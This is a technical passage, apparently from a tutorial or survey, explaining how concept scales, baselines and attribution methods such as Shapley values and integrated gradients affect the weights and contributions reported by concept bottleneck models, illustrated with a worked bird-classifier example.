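$$c'_k = a_k\, c_k , \qquad w'_{r,k} = \frac{w_{r,k}}{a_k} .$$

The contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ is then

$$w'_{r,k}\, c'_k = \frac{w_{r,k}}{a_k}\; a_k\, c_k = w_{r,k}\, c_k ,$$

which is what it was before. Each class score is the sum of these contributions and a bias term that nobody has touched, so the class scores stay the same on every input, and so do the probabilities. But the weight can now have any size. To turn a weight of 40 into a weight of $t$, choose $a_k = 40/t$.

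In the cardinal model, "has a beak" has the largest weight, 40. If the developers recorded its score in hundredths, the photograph would score 31 instead of 0.31, and the weight would be 0.40. The beak would still contribute 12.4 points, but it would rank last by weight magnitude, behind red plumage at 25 and webbed feet at −20. The model's predictions would be the same with either unit.

A network can also contain such a constant that no one chose. The layer that produces the concept scores is often linear. Doubling its output for one concept and halving that concept's weights in the head changes the weights but not the function the model computes.

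Rescaling a concept's scores doesn't change the sign of its weights, and a weight of zero stays zero. If "red plumage" has twice as large a weight for "cardinal" as for "tanager", it still does after rescaling, because the same constant divides both weights. But rescaling can change how the weights of two concepts compare within one class, which is the comparison people make when they rank concepts by weight.

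### Why scale matters during training

The proof covers a head that someone converts after training. If training has no penalty on the weights, the units of the scores make no difference to the best achievable predictions, since the head can compensate for any unit. With an elastic net penalty, they do make a difference. A head that makes the same predictions from the rescaled scores has the penalty

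$$\lambda \left[ \alpha \sum_{r,k} \frac{|w_{r,k}|}{a_k} + (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{r,k} \frac{w_{r,k}^2}{a_k^2} \right],$$

where $w_{r,k}$ is still the original weight. Rescaling the concepts therefore amounts to setting a separate penalty for each one. Halving a concept's scores doubles what it costs in the absolute-value part (the L1 penalty) and quadruples what it costs in the squared part (the L2 penalty).

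In the cardinal model, a concept's contribution to the class score has a standard deviation of one point over the training images when its weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the concept's scores. That weight is 20 for webbed feet, 25 for red plumage and 100 for the beak. For the same effect on the class score, the penalty on the beak's weight is therefore four times the penalty on red plumage's weight under L1, and sixteen times under L2.

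Scale also affects which concepts survive in a sparse head. Let $e_r$ be the model's error for class $r$ on an image: $1 - p_r$ if the image belongs to the class and $-p_r$ if it doesn't. If training minimizes the average loss plus the elastic net, and the bias term carries no penalty, the weight $w_{r,k}$ is exactly zero when

$$\bigl|\operatorname{corr}(e_r, c_k)\bigr| \cdot \operatorname{sd}(e_r) \cdot \operatorname{sd}(c_k) \;\le\; \lambda\alpha .$$

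The left side is how fast the loss would fall if the weight moved away from zero, and the right side is how fast the penalty would rise. The correlation doesn't depend on the units of the concept score, but the last factor does. With a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the red-plumage score, the beak score would have to correlate four times as strongly with the remaining errors to get a nonzero weight.

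A zero weight in a sparse head means that the concept plays no part in that class's score. The concept may still be informative, because small concept scores need a large weight to have much effect, and the sparsity penalty may have pushed that weight to zero.

### What one unit means for each kind of score

CBMs use at least five kinds of concept score, and a weight means something different for each.

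| Kind of score | Possible values | Meaning of a one-unit rise |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 0 or 1 | From absent to present |
| Probability | 0 to 1 | From certainly absent to certainly present |
| Concept logit | Any number | The odds that the concept is present grow 2.72 times |
| CLIP similarity (cosine) | −1 to 1 | From unrelated to perfectly aligned, far more than images differ in practice |
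| Projection in a post-hoc CBM | Any number | A move through the network's internal space as long as the concept's vector |

Even yes-or-no labels can be coded on different scales, such as 0 and 1 or −1 and +1. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* uses −1 for absent and +1 for present when it trains classifiers on the human annotations in CUB, the standard bird dataset. The step from absent to present is then two units instead of one, so a weight is half what it would be with 0 and 1.

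Probabilities and logits contain the same information, but no constant converts a weight for one into a weight for the other. A one-unit rise in the logit takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. When a concept's probability is already high, a further rise in its logit therefore still affects a head that takes logits, but barely affects one that takes probabilities. De Santis and colleagues train the concept layer of their model, M-CBM, through probabilities, then discard the sigmoid function and give the head the logits.

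CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, turns an image and a phrase into two vectors. If both vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. These cosine similarities have no natural zero and often cover a narrow range, as in the cardinal example, where the invented scores of two images typically differ by a few hundredths.

For label-free CBMs, Oikarinen and colleagues train a new concept layer so that each concept's scores rise and fall with CLIP's similarities for the same phrase over the training images. They standardize and cube both sets of numbers before comparing them, so that the images with the highest values count most. Because of the standardization, multiplying all of a concept's scores by ten doesn't change the training objective. This step therefore leaves the scale of the raw scores arbitrary, and a weight attached to them would be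 close to meaningless.

Post-hoc CBMs have a less obvious problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues represent concept $k$ by a vector $v_k$ and score an image with internal description $f(x)$ as

$$c_k(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), v_k \rangle}{\lVert v_k \rVert^2} .$$

Doubling the length of $v_k$ doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, which halves the score. Dividing by the length instead of its square would have made the score independent of the length. When the concept vectors come from labelled examples, their length has little to do with the concept's importance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit a linear support vector machine to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. A wide gap between the two groups usually gives a short vector and hence large scores. They then apply the elastic net penalty to the final head's weights on these scores, so a concept that was harder to separate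 in those 100 images tends to incur a larger penalty for the same effect on the output.

Different kinds of scores aren't comparable either. The audit blurs the part of the bird that a concept refers to and records how far the concept's score falls. The average fall was 0.437 in a model with cosine scores and 0.034 in one with probabilities. Cosine scores run from −1 to 1 and probabilities from 0 to 1, so the audit compares each fall only with the effect of blurring other regions in the same model.

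### Standardized scores

The usual remedy is to standardize each concept score before it reaches the head. If $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of concept $k$ over the training images, the head receives

$$z_k = \frac{c_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} ,$$

and a one-unit rise is now one standard deviation for every concept. To keep the same predictions, each weight must grow by the factor that the scores shrank by:

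$$\tilde{w}_{r,k} = \sigma_k\, w_{r,k} .$$

(Subtracting the mean moves each concept's zero point, which changes its contributions and the bias term but not its weight.)

In the cardinal model, the weights of 25, 40 and −20 become 1.0, 0.4 and −1.0, and "has a beak" falls from first to last in magnitude. This is the rescaling from the proof with $a_k = 1/\sigma_k$, so the data determine the constant.

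Standardizing the scores also makes the weight easier to interpret. The absolute standardized weight, $|\tilde{w}_{r,k}| = |w_{r,k}|\,\sigma_k$, is the standard deviation of the concept's contributions over the training images, which is Achen's importance for dispersion. Measuring the score from another baseline doesn't change this standard deviation, because it only subtracts a constant from every contribution. Standardizing thus brings the two measures of importance closer together, because ranking concepts by weight now ranks them by how much their contributions typically vary. The contributions on one photograph can still come in a very different order.

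Three of the CBMs described earlier standardize their scores. Srivastava and colleagues standardize each concept logit in VLG-CBM using its mean and variance over the training set, and report that label-free CBMs also normalize their scores before the final layer. De Santis and colleagues standardize the scores in M-CBM because GLM-SAGA, the solver that all three models use to fit the sparse head, assumes standardized inputs.

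The elastic net treats concepts more evenly when their scores are standardized. With $\operatorname{sd}(c_k) = 1$ for every concept, whether a concept gets a nonzero weight for a given class depends only on its correlation with the model's errors. A unit of weight also produces the same spread in the class score for every concept. So when Srivastava and colleagues prune a trained head to an exact number of weights by deleting the smallest ones, they delete the concepts whose contributions vary least. With raw scores, the same rule could delete an influential concept whose weight is small only because its scores are large.

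The weights 1.0, 0.4 and −1.0 come from converting a finished head, and a head trained on standardized scores from the same data will usually have different weights. If training had penalized the original weights of 25, 40 and −20, the penalty would have shrunk the beak's weight more than the others. Standardizing the scores before training removes this imbalance.

### Objections from political science and epidemiology

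Social scientists and epidemiologists were arguing about standardized coefficients long before CBMs existed. The political scientist Gary King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a model of the number of times a person visits the doctor in a year:

$$\text{visits} = 10 - 1.5 \times \text{apples} - 0.25 \times \text{oranges} + 2 \times \text{opinion of doctors} .$$

Someone who can buy only one piece of fruit should choose the apple. But if apples cost 50 cents and oranges 5 cents, a dollar spent on oranges prevents five visits, while a dollar spent on apples prevents three. Both comparisons work because they use a common unit, a piece of fruit in the first and a dollar in the second. The third variable is a rating from 1 to 10, which has no common unit with apples. King argues that standardizing variables doesn't make them comparable if they weren't already.

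King also objects that a standardized coefficient mixes the relationship between the variables with the amount of variation in the data. In his example, three observations have $x$ values of 2, 4 and 4 and $y$ values of 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardized coefficient is 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation, $x = 20$ and $y = 9.5$, which lies exactly on the fitted line. The slope is still 0.25, but the standardized coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98. King's coefficient is divided by the standard deviation of $y$, which grows along with that of $x$ and limits the increase. A CBM's standardized weight isn't divided by the standard deviation of $y$, so in this example it would rise more, from 0.29 to 2.10.

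Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, make a related criticism of standardized coefficients in epidemiology. If an exposure has the same effect in two populations but varies more in one, its standardized coefficients will differ, and readers may wrongly conclude that the effects do too. University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* notes that such problems arise even without dividing by the outcome's standard deviation, and repeats Fox and Weisberg's comparison of standardization to an elastic ruler.

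A concept's standardized weight also depends on the photographs used to compute it. Suppose the developers of the cardinal model recompute its standardized weights on a new set of photographs, in which many birds face away from the camera. The standard deviation of the beak score rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so its standardized weight rises from 0.4 to 2.0 and "has a beak" moves from last place to first. The model itself hasn't changed, and it would still give the original photograph a class score of 4.4.

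How much this matters depends on the question. King and Greenland's group were concerned with coefficients as estimates of how the world works, which shouldn't depend on who happened to be in the sample. When the aim is to explain a CBM, the weights of its head are the actual numbers behind its predictions, not estimates of that kind. It is also reasonable to ask what makes the class score vary among a given set of photographs, and the answer should depend on the photographs. But that answer may not hold for other data. A hospital that installs an x-ray model can't assume that standardized weights from the developer's patients describe what drives predictions among its own.

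King says that researchers usually want to know either the relationship alone or the relationship and the variation separately. CBM developers can easily provide both by publishing each raw weight next to the standard deviation of the concept's scores. King wants researchers to decide variable by variable rather than out of habit, and he allows that standardized units may be more natural for some psychological and attitude scales. CLIP similarities seem to be a good candidate for this exception, since hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of what a similarity of 0.31 means. Five years later, in a reply to a critic titled *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, King (1991) accepted that standardized coefficients can yield some useful information, though he still called them usually problematic.

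### Correlated concepts

The statistician Johan Bring raised another objection in 1994, which Gelman summarizes. A coefficient describes how the prediction changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed, but the ordinary standard deviation measures how much that variable varies when the others vary too. Suppose the cardinal model also had a "red crest" concept whose scores nearly always rose and fell with those for "red plumage". Few pairs of photographs would then differ by a full standard deviation in red plumage without also differing in red crest.

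Bring's correction uses only the variation in each variable that the other variables can't predict. If the other concepts predicted 91% of the variance in the red-plumage score, the remaining standard deviation would be $\sqrt{1 - 0.91} = 0.3$ times the original. Red plumage's standardized weight would fall from 1.0 to about 0.3, below the beak's 0.4 if the beak score were unrelated to the others. University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* derives from Bring's paper that, in ordinary regression, corrected effects rank variables in the same order as their t-statistics, which are the coefficients divided by their standard errors. A sparse head doesn't have ordinary t-statistics, because the penalty shrinks the weights, but developers could still calculate the corrected standard deviations. This check would be worthwhile because concepts such as "red crest" and "red plumage"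 often occur together.

### Rare yes-or-no concepts

Standardization is awkward for concepts that are either present or absent. If a concept is present in a fraction $p$ of the images, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)} ,$$

which is 0.5 for a concept present in half the images, 0.3 for one present in 10% and about 0.1 for one present in 1%. Imagine that "banded leg" appears in 1% of the photographs and has a weight of 5. Its standardized weight is only 0.5, half that of a concept with a weight of 2 that appears in every second photograph. Yet when a leg band does appear, it raises the class score by 5 points, and the common concept raises it by 2.

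On the standardized scale, going from no band to a band raises the score by about ten units. The weight gives the effect of a one-unit rise, which never occurs in the photographs. Leaving the score as 0 or 1 avoids this problem, but the choice of scale also affects the L1 penalty. To add 5 points, the rare concept needs a weight of 5 on the original scale but only 0.5 on the standardized one, so standardization cuts its penalty by nine-tenths. For a concept present in half the images, standardization cuts the penalty only by half. The rare concept therefore enters a sparse head more easily after standardization, even though there is little evidence about it. The bird dataset has about 5,900 training images, so a concept present in 1% of them appears in only about 59.

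According to the audit, Koh's team removed many of the rarest concepts in advance by dropping attributes present in too few species, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. CBMs with thousands of concepts proposed by a language model don't necessarily have such a filter.

### Dividing by two standard deviations

Gelman (2008) proposes dividing each numeric variable by two standard deviations and leaving yes-or-no variables on their original scale. For a yes-or-no variable that is equally often 0 and 1, two standard deviations are exactly 1, the whole step from absent to present. For a numeric variable, two standard deviations are roughly the step from a low value to a high one, so the coefficients of both kinds of variable describe similar comparisons. Dividing by one standard deviation would make the numeric variables look half as important as they should next to the yes-or-no ones.

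His main example predicts which American party a person identifies with, on a seven-point scale. Before rescaling, the coefficient for being Black is −0.98 and the coefficient for the parents' party is 0.49. Rescaling divides the parents' party by two standard deviations, or 3.4 points, so its coefficient becomes 1.66, larger in magnitude than the coefficient for being Black.

The proposal doesn't change the ranking in a CBM whose concepts all have numeric scores, because it doubles every standardized weight. The cardinal model's weights would become 2.0, 0.8 and −2.0. It can change the ranking when a model has both numeric and yes-or-no concepts. Suppose the cardinal model also used a yes-or-no concept, "snow in the background", with a weight of 1.5, and half of the photographs showed snow. If its developers applied the usual standardization to the numeric scores and left the snow scores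 unchanged, snow would outrank red plumage by 1.5 to 1.0, whereas on Gelman's scale red plumage would rank higher, with a weight of 2.0 to snow's 1.5.

Gelman mostly concedes the earlier critics' points. He agrees that rescaling doesn't settle questions about causes, remove Bring's problem with correlated variables or make models of different datasets comparable. But he argues that people will look at tables of coefficients anyway, and that a sensible automatic scale is better than whatever units the data file happened to use. He also concedes that rare yes-or-no variables remain difficult. For a variable split 90% to 10%, two standard deviations are only 0.6, so leaving it unscaled gives it a larger step than the numeric variables. He adds that one could argue the full step from no to yes exaggerates the importance of something so uncommon.

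The software that implements his method leaves this decision to the user. Gelman and Su's manual page, *standardize {arm}*, lists five ways to treat yes-or-no variables, including full rescaling and no change at all. An R forum thread, *Should I center/scale dummy variables?*, recommends rescaling them for penalized models, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients. The scale that makes a sparse CBM's weights easiest to read may therefore not be the best one for training. Developers can train the head on one scale and convert the weights to another for display without changing any prediction.

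### Contributions of 0.02 and contributions of 100

Contributions don't depend on the units of the concept scores, as the proof showed, but they can still differ greatly between models. Srivastava and colleagues compare explanations from several CBMs for the same three bird photographs. The models include LaBo, which takes its concept scores from CLIP, and LM4CV, which learns a limited set of concepts in CLIP's internal space and connects all of them to every class.

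| Model | Largest positive contributions | Sum of all concepts outside the top five |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.02 each | 41.25 to 42.29 |
| Label-free CBM | About 0.8 to 2.1 | 4.22 to 5.53 |
| LM4CV | About 63 to 141 | −171.50 to −257.02 |

For one photograph, LaBo's five leading concepts, which include "colors are very vibrant and beautiful", together add about 0.1 to a class score of over 41. None of the remaining concepts can contribute more than any of these five, so it takes at least 1,650 of them to make up the other 41.25 points. A user who saw only the top five, drawn as bars of equal length, could not tell that almost all of the score came from other concepts.

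LM4CV's explanations look far more decisive. In one case, "long, straight orange bill" contributes 141.48 points, but the remaining concepts together subtract 257.02. If its scores are cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1, a contribution of 141 requires a weight of at least 141. Such large weights are unsurprising if the similarities differ only slightly between images and training does little to limit the weights. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that LM4CV's negative contributions come from connecting every class to every concept, including irrelevant ones.

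LaBo's 41 points could be nearly the same for all 200 species, in which case softmax would cancel them out. The difference in size therefore doesn't show that a bill matters thousands of times more to LM4CV than vibrant colours do to LaBo.

The number of concepts explains only part of the contrast. When Srivastava and colleagues restricted both models to about five concepts per class, LaBo's largest contribution for the first photograph rose from 0.02 to 3.98, and concepts outside the top five contributed almost nothing. LM4CV's largest contribution also rose, from 101.08 to 382.61, but was partly offset by one of −243.90. LM4CV therefore still has large opposing contributions even when the list of concepts is complete.

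### Images that raise every score at once

Standardization puts different concepts on a common scale, but the scale can also vary from one image to the next. In a standard CBM, the logit for concept $k$ is the product of a concept vector $v_k$ and the image's internal description $f(x)$, which is

$$c_k(x) = \lVert v_k \rVert \, \lVert f(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. The angle measures how well the image matches the concept. The length of $f(x)$ is the same for all concepts, so an image with a longer description gets larger scores, positive and negative, across the board.

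The CUB audit finds that in a standard CBM, the product of the two lengths explains 99.7% of the variance in concept scores and the cosine explains 0.3%. Images with longer descriptions also tend to have more saturated concepts (correlation 0.575), meaning concepts with scores so extreme that the probability is close to 0 or 1.

To separate the two factors, the audit trains the model again with one or both lengths fixed at 1.

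| Lengths fixed at 1 | Variance explained by length | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.7% | 82.8% | 39.8% |
| Image description | 65.1% | 81.2% | 18.3% |
| Concept vectors | 99.5% | 83.6% | 40.4% |
| Both | 0% | 81.6% | 3.4% |

When the audit fixes the length of the image description, the average length of the concept vectors grows from 0.98 to 4.30. The vectors grow to compensate for the limit on the image description, which is the rescaling described in the proof, occurring within the first stage.

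Concept accuracy hardly changes in any of the four versions. The formula suggests this is because the model uses the sign of a logit to decide whether a concept is present. Lengths are never negative, so the sign depends only on the angle. Species accuracy collapses without magnitude, so the audit concludes that magnitude carries information about the species beyond how well the image matches each concept.

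That is plausible, but the collapse may also have occurred because the head learned poorly from such a narrow range of outputs. With both lengths fixed, every logit lies between −1 and 1 and every probability between 27% and 73%. In the same audit, a linear classifier fitted afterwards to the cosine scores of a different network identifies 65% of species, so using cosine scores doesn't in itself rule out good predictions.

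Either way, the result makes it harder to compare images by their contributions. Suppose two photographs match each concept equally well, but the second has an internal description 1.5 times as long. Every logit and every contribution measured from zero is then 1.5 times as large in the second photograph. Standardization can't correct this, because it divides a concept's scores by the same number in every image.

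## Baselines and the bias term

A concept's contribution depends on its baseline, the score that counts as zero evidence. Moving the baseline changes the contribution but not the weight. When the scores are rescaled, the weight changes to compensate, so the contribution stays the same. In the cardinal example, switching between two ordinary baselines changes whether the beak or the red plumage contributed most, and whether the webbed-feet score counted for or against "cardinal".

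### Moving the zero point

Suppose someone subtracts a constant $\beta_k$ from every score of concept $k$, so that the head receives $c'_k = c_k - \beta_k$. To keep the predictions the same, the weights stay as they are and each class's bias term becomes

$$b'_r = b_r + \sum_k w_{r,k}\,\beta_k .$$

The new class score is then

$$\sum_k w_{r,k}(c_k - \beta_k) + b_r + \sum_k w_{r,k}\,\beta_k \;=\; \sum_k w_{r,k}\,c_k + b_r \;=\; s_r ,$$

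which is the old one. Each contribution falls by $w_{r,k}\,\beta_k$ on every input, and the bias term absorbs the difference. The new bias term is the class score of an imaginary input whose concept scores all equal their baselines.

The table works this out for the cardinal photograph, first with baselines of zero and then with the training means.

| Term | From zero | From the training means |
|---|---|---|
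| Red plumage | 25 × 0.28 = 7.0 | 25 × (0.28 − 0.20) = 2.0 |
| Has a beak | 40 × 0.31 = 12.4 | 40 × (0.31 − 0.30) = 0.4 |
| Webbed feet | −20 × 0.10 = −2.0 | −20 × (0.10 − 0.15) = 1.0 |
| Bias term | −13.0 | −13 + 5.0 + 12.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Class score | 4.4 | 4.4 |

When the baseline changes from zero to the training average, "has a beak" drops from first place to last, because the average training photograph also gets 12.0 of its 12.4 points. The contribution of "webbed feet" changes from negative to positive, because its weight is negative and its score is above zero but below average.

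If the weight $w_{r,k}$ is nonzero, choosing the baseline $\beta_k = c_k - t/w_{r,k}$ gives concept $k$ a contribution of $t$, for any value of $t$. A bar chart of contributions is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline is given.

Unlike rescaling, moving the baseline doesn't interfere with the training of a sparse head, because the elastic net penalty doesn't apply to the bias term.

The baseline also cancels when a user compares two images, so the second image in effect serves as the baseline for the first. If a second photograph scores 0.24 for red plumage, the concept adds $25 \times (0.28 - 0.24) = 1.0$ point more to the first photograph than to the second, whatever the baseline.

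### What to compare an image with

Contributions add up to the difference between an image's class score and the baseline's class score, so the baseline determines what the image is compared with. To add three more baselines to the example, suppose that training photographs of cardinals have mean scores of 0.30 for red plumage, 0.31 for a beak and 0.09 for webbed feet, and that images that clearly lack these concepts score about 0.18, 0.25 and 0.10. Suppose also that the model is a yes-or-no detector that predicts "cardinal" whenever the class score is above 0.

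| Baseline | Red plumage | Has a beak | Webbed feet | Class score at the baseline | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.0 | 12.4 | −2.0 | −13.0 | How do the raw scores add up? |
| Training mean | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Why does this image score higher than average? |
| Mean for cardinals | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 5.1 | How does it differ from a typical cardinal? |
| Concept absent | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | What did the concepts in the image add? |
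| Nearest point on the decision boundary | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | What smallest change would alter the prediction? |

Zero is a sensible baseline when a score of 0 means that the concept is absent, as it does for probabilities and for labels of 0 and 1. For concept logits, a zero baseline means a 50% chance that the concept is present. If the labels are −1 and +1, zero is halfway between absent and present and matches neither label. For CLIP similarities, zero is far below the usual range, so the beak's 12.4 points come from a comparison with an image that scores zero, and the dataset probably contains no such image.

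The training mean is easy to calculate for any kind of score. Using it as the baseline answers a question people often have, but the answer depends on which cases are averaged. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the example of a model that predicts a driver's probability of crashing. By their account, Shapley values explain how the prediction for one driver differs from the average over all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers. A young driver's age might account for much of the difference from the average over all drivers but almost none of the difference from the average over similar drivers.

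The class mean is a useful baseline for finding what is unusual about an image, but a poor one for explaining why the model predicted "cardinal". This bird is slightly less red than most cardinals, so red plumage contributes −0.5, which a user could easily take to mean that redness counted against "cardinal".

Measuring from the score of an absent concept is probably closest to what people mean when they ask what a concept added, but that score can be hard to find. If people have labelled the training images, developers can average a concept's scores over the images without it. Many CBMs have no such labels. Hardly any bird photographs lack a beak, so the developers of the cardinal model might also need pictures of things other than birds.

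A model can also learn such a baseline. In the CBM that mistook an electric ray for a stingray, Schrodi and colleagues subtract a trainable offset from each concept's similarity score and replace any negative result with zero, so a concept that scores below its offset contributes nothing to any class. But training sets the offsets to make predictions accurate and sparse, so they may not match the point at which a person would call the concept absent.

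The decision boundary is where the prediction changes, and it contains many possible baselines. The obvious choice is the point nearest to the image. For a detector with its threshold at 0, the contributions from that point are

$$\frac{w_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}\; s ,$$

where $s$ is the class score. They are proportional to the squared weights on every image, so this baseline brings back the ranking by weight, along with its dependence on units. With standardized scores, the nearest point is a different one and the contributions become 2.0, 0.3 and 2.0. Real images close to the boundary would make a more informative comparison.

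### What a standardized score of zero means

Standardizing a CBM's concept scores makes the training mean the baseline, because the mean is subtracted from each score. Dividing by the standard deviation has no effect on the contributions. The bar charts in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper therefore show contributions relative to the average training image.

This matters when someone tries to remove a concept by setting its score to zero. If a user of the cardinal model sets the raw score for webbed feet to 0, which is lower than any photograph is likely to get, the class score rises from 4.4 to 6.4. If the head takes standardized scores and the user sets that one to 0, the edit strengthens the concept the user meant to remove. It is equivalent to raising the raw score from 0.10 to its mean of 0.15, and the class score falls to 3.4.

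Oikarinen and colleagues corrected an error in their ImageNet model with an edit of this kind. The model had labelled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and had given the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70. When they set that score to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer". Since the scores are standardized, the edit replaced a very high hat score with an average one.

How close "average" is to "absent" depends on how common the concept is. The mean of a yes-or-no concept is the fraction of images that show it. If 1% of images show a hat, a standardized score of 0 corresponds to a raw score of 0.01, which is nearly absent. If 90% of images show a beak, the same standardized score corresponds to a raw score of 0.90, which is nearly present. Removing the beak would require a standardized score of −3. The hat edit therefore probably did roughly what was intended, but the same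 edit would fail for a common concept.

### Shapley values on a linear head

The training mean is also the baseline in Shapley values, a widely used way to divide a prediction among its inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where players earn a payoff together and have to share it. A player's Shapley value is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For a CBM, the players are the concepts and the payoff is the class score.

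The method needs a payoff for each incomplete group of players. Aas and colleagues use the expected prediction when only the features in the group are known. If the concepts are independent, the known scores give no information about the unknown ones, which therefore stay at their training means on average. For a linear head and a set $S$ of known concepts, the payoff is

$$v(S) = b_r + \sum_{k \in S} w_{r,k}\,c_k + \sum_{k \notin S} w_{r,k}\,\mu_k .$$

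When concept $j$ joins, its term moves from the second sum to the first, and the payoff changes by

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = w_{r,j}\,(c_j - \mu_j) .$$

The set $S$ doesn't appear on the right, so the change is the same in every order and the average equals it:

$$\phi_j = w_{r,j}\,(c_j - \mu_j) .$$

The payoff with no concepts known, $\phi_0 = b_r + \sum_k w_{r,k}\,\mu_k$, is the average class score. In the cardinal model it is 1.0. Learning the red-plumage score raises the expected class score to 3.0, then the beak score raises it to 3.4 and the webbed-feet score to 4.4. These concepts add 2.0, 0.4 and 1.0 points respectively, regardless of the order in which they are learned.

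The formula also greatly reduces computation, because each Shapley value takes only one subtraction and one multiplication when the head is linear and the concepts are independent. In general, the number of possible sets doubles with every added concept, and Aas and colleagues consider exact Shapley values intractable for more than about ten features.

### Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients

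Several other attribution methods give the same result on a linear head if they use the same baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the class score by the concept score, or by its distance from a baseline if there is one. On a linear head the slope is the weight, so the result is $w_{r,k}(c_k - \beta_k)$. Occlusion replaces one concept's score with its baseline and records how far the class score falls:

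$$\bigl(w_{r,k}\,c_k + \text{other terms}\bigr) - \bigl(w_{r,k}\,\beta_k + \text{other terms}\bigr) = w_{r,k}(c_k - \beta_k) .$$

Integrated gradients moves all the scores in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope along the way. The slope never changes, so

$$(c_k - \beta_k)\int_0^1 w_{r,k}\, d\alpha = w_{r,k}(c_k - \beta_k) .$$

With baselines of zero, all three methods give 7.0, 12.4 and −2.0 for the cardinal photograph. With the training means as baselines, they give 2.0, 0.4 and 1.0, the same as the Shapley values. So if one method ranks the beak first on this head and another ranks red plumage first, they must be using different baselines.

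Developers can easily change the baseline by accident. Gradient times input usually has no baseline setting, so its baseline is implicitly zero. This means it measures contributions from a score of zero when the scores are raw, but from the training mean when they are standardized. Two developers could run the method on raw and standardized versions of the same model, with identical predictions, and get different top concepts.

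Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, derive formulas for these and other methods, always with a baseline of zero. They study ordinary networks and extract concepts from the layer before the last. The class score is linear in those concepts, so the mathematics is the same as for a CBM with a linear head. Plain slopes and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, both reduce to the weight. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients reduce to the weight times the score. VarGrad, which measures how much the slope varies, gives every concept an importance of zero. (Their formula for integrated gradients has an extra factor of ½, which doesn't follow from their definition but doesn't affect the ranking.)

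Fel and colleagues then prove that the methods based on weight times score are optimal on three tests. One test sets the concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and measures how quickly the class score falls. Another removes random groups of concepts and measures whether the fall in the class score correlates with the group's total importance. On a linear head, the fall equals the total importance, so the correlation is perfect.

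These proofs are good evidence for using contributions rather than weights, but they don't support zero over other baselines. The tests remove a concept by setting it to zero, and ranking concepts by their contributions from a given baseline does best when the test sets removed concepts to that same baseline. If the first test used training means instead, removing the cardinal photograph's concepts in order of their contributions from zero (beak, plumage, feet) would lower the class score from 4.4 to 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0. Removing them in order of their contributions from the mean (plumage, feet, beak) would lower it faster, to 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0.

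Zero was a natural baseline for Fel and colleagues because their preferred method of extracting concepts never produces a negative score, so zero is the lowest possible amount of a concept. That reason doesn't apply to logits or CLIP similarities, so a CBM developer who relies on the theorem still has to choose a baseline. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept explanations, uses gradient times input partly because of this theorem. It then defines a concept's global importance for a class as its largest value over the training images that the model assigns to that class.

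### Correlated concepts

The simple Shapley formula assumes that concepts are independent, but concepts such as "red crest" and "red plumage" are not. When concepts are related, the Shapley values vary with how the method fills in the scores it treats as unknown.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of filling in the unknown scores. The interventional version draws them from the training data without regard to the known scores. For a linear model, it gives $w_{r,k}(c_k - \mu_k)$ however correlated the features are. The observational version uses values that are likely given the known scores, which spreads credit among correlated features.

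The observational version can even give credit to a concept that the head doesn't use. Suppose the cardinal model also scored "red crest" but gave it a weight of zero. Suppose too that the crest and red plumage scores have a correlation of 0.9, that each predicts the other linearly, and that both are unrelated to the other concepts. In the photograph, both scores are two standard deviations above average. From the crest score alone, one would expect a plumage score 1.8 standard deviations above average, which is worth 1.8 points. The crest therefore gets 1.8 points if it is added before the plumage and none if it is added after. Averaging over the two orders gives the crest 0.9 points and red plumage 1.1 instead of 2.0.

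Chen and colleagues observed the same effect with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance, while the observational version gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. They point out that this could help reveal bias, since a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers deliberately excluded.

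Researchers disagree about which version is right. Aas and colleagues treat the observational values as the true ones, and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and that the interventional version is better for most explanations of a model. A common objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs, such as a bird with an average amount of red plumage and a bright red crest. This doesn't affect the calculation for a linear head, since only the means matter, but the comparison may not correspond to any real bird.

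To support their view, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values, set up to ten of them to the mean in each order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. The result couldn't have come out the other way, because that ranking orders features by how much setting them to the mean changes the prediction, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment does show that the observational ranking is bad for that task.

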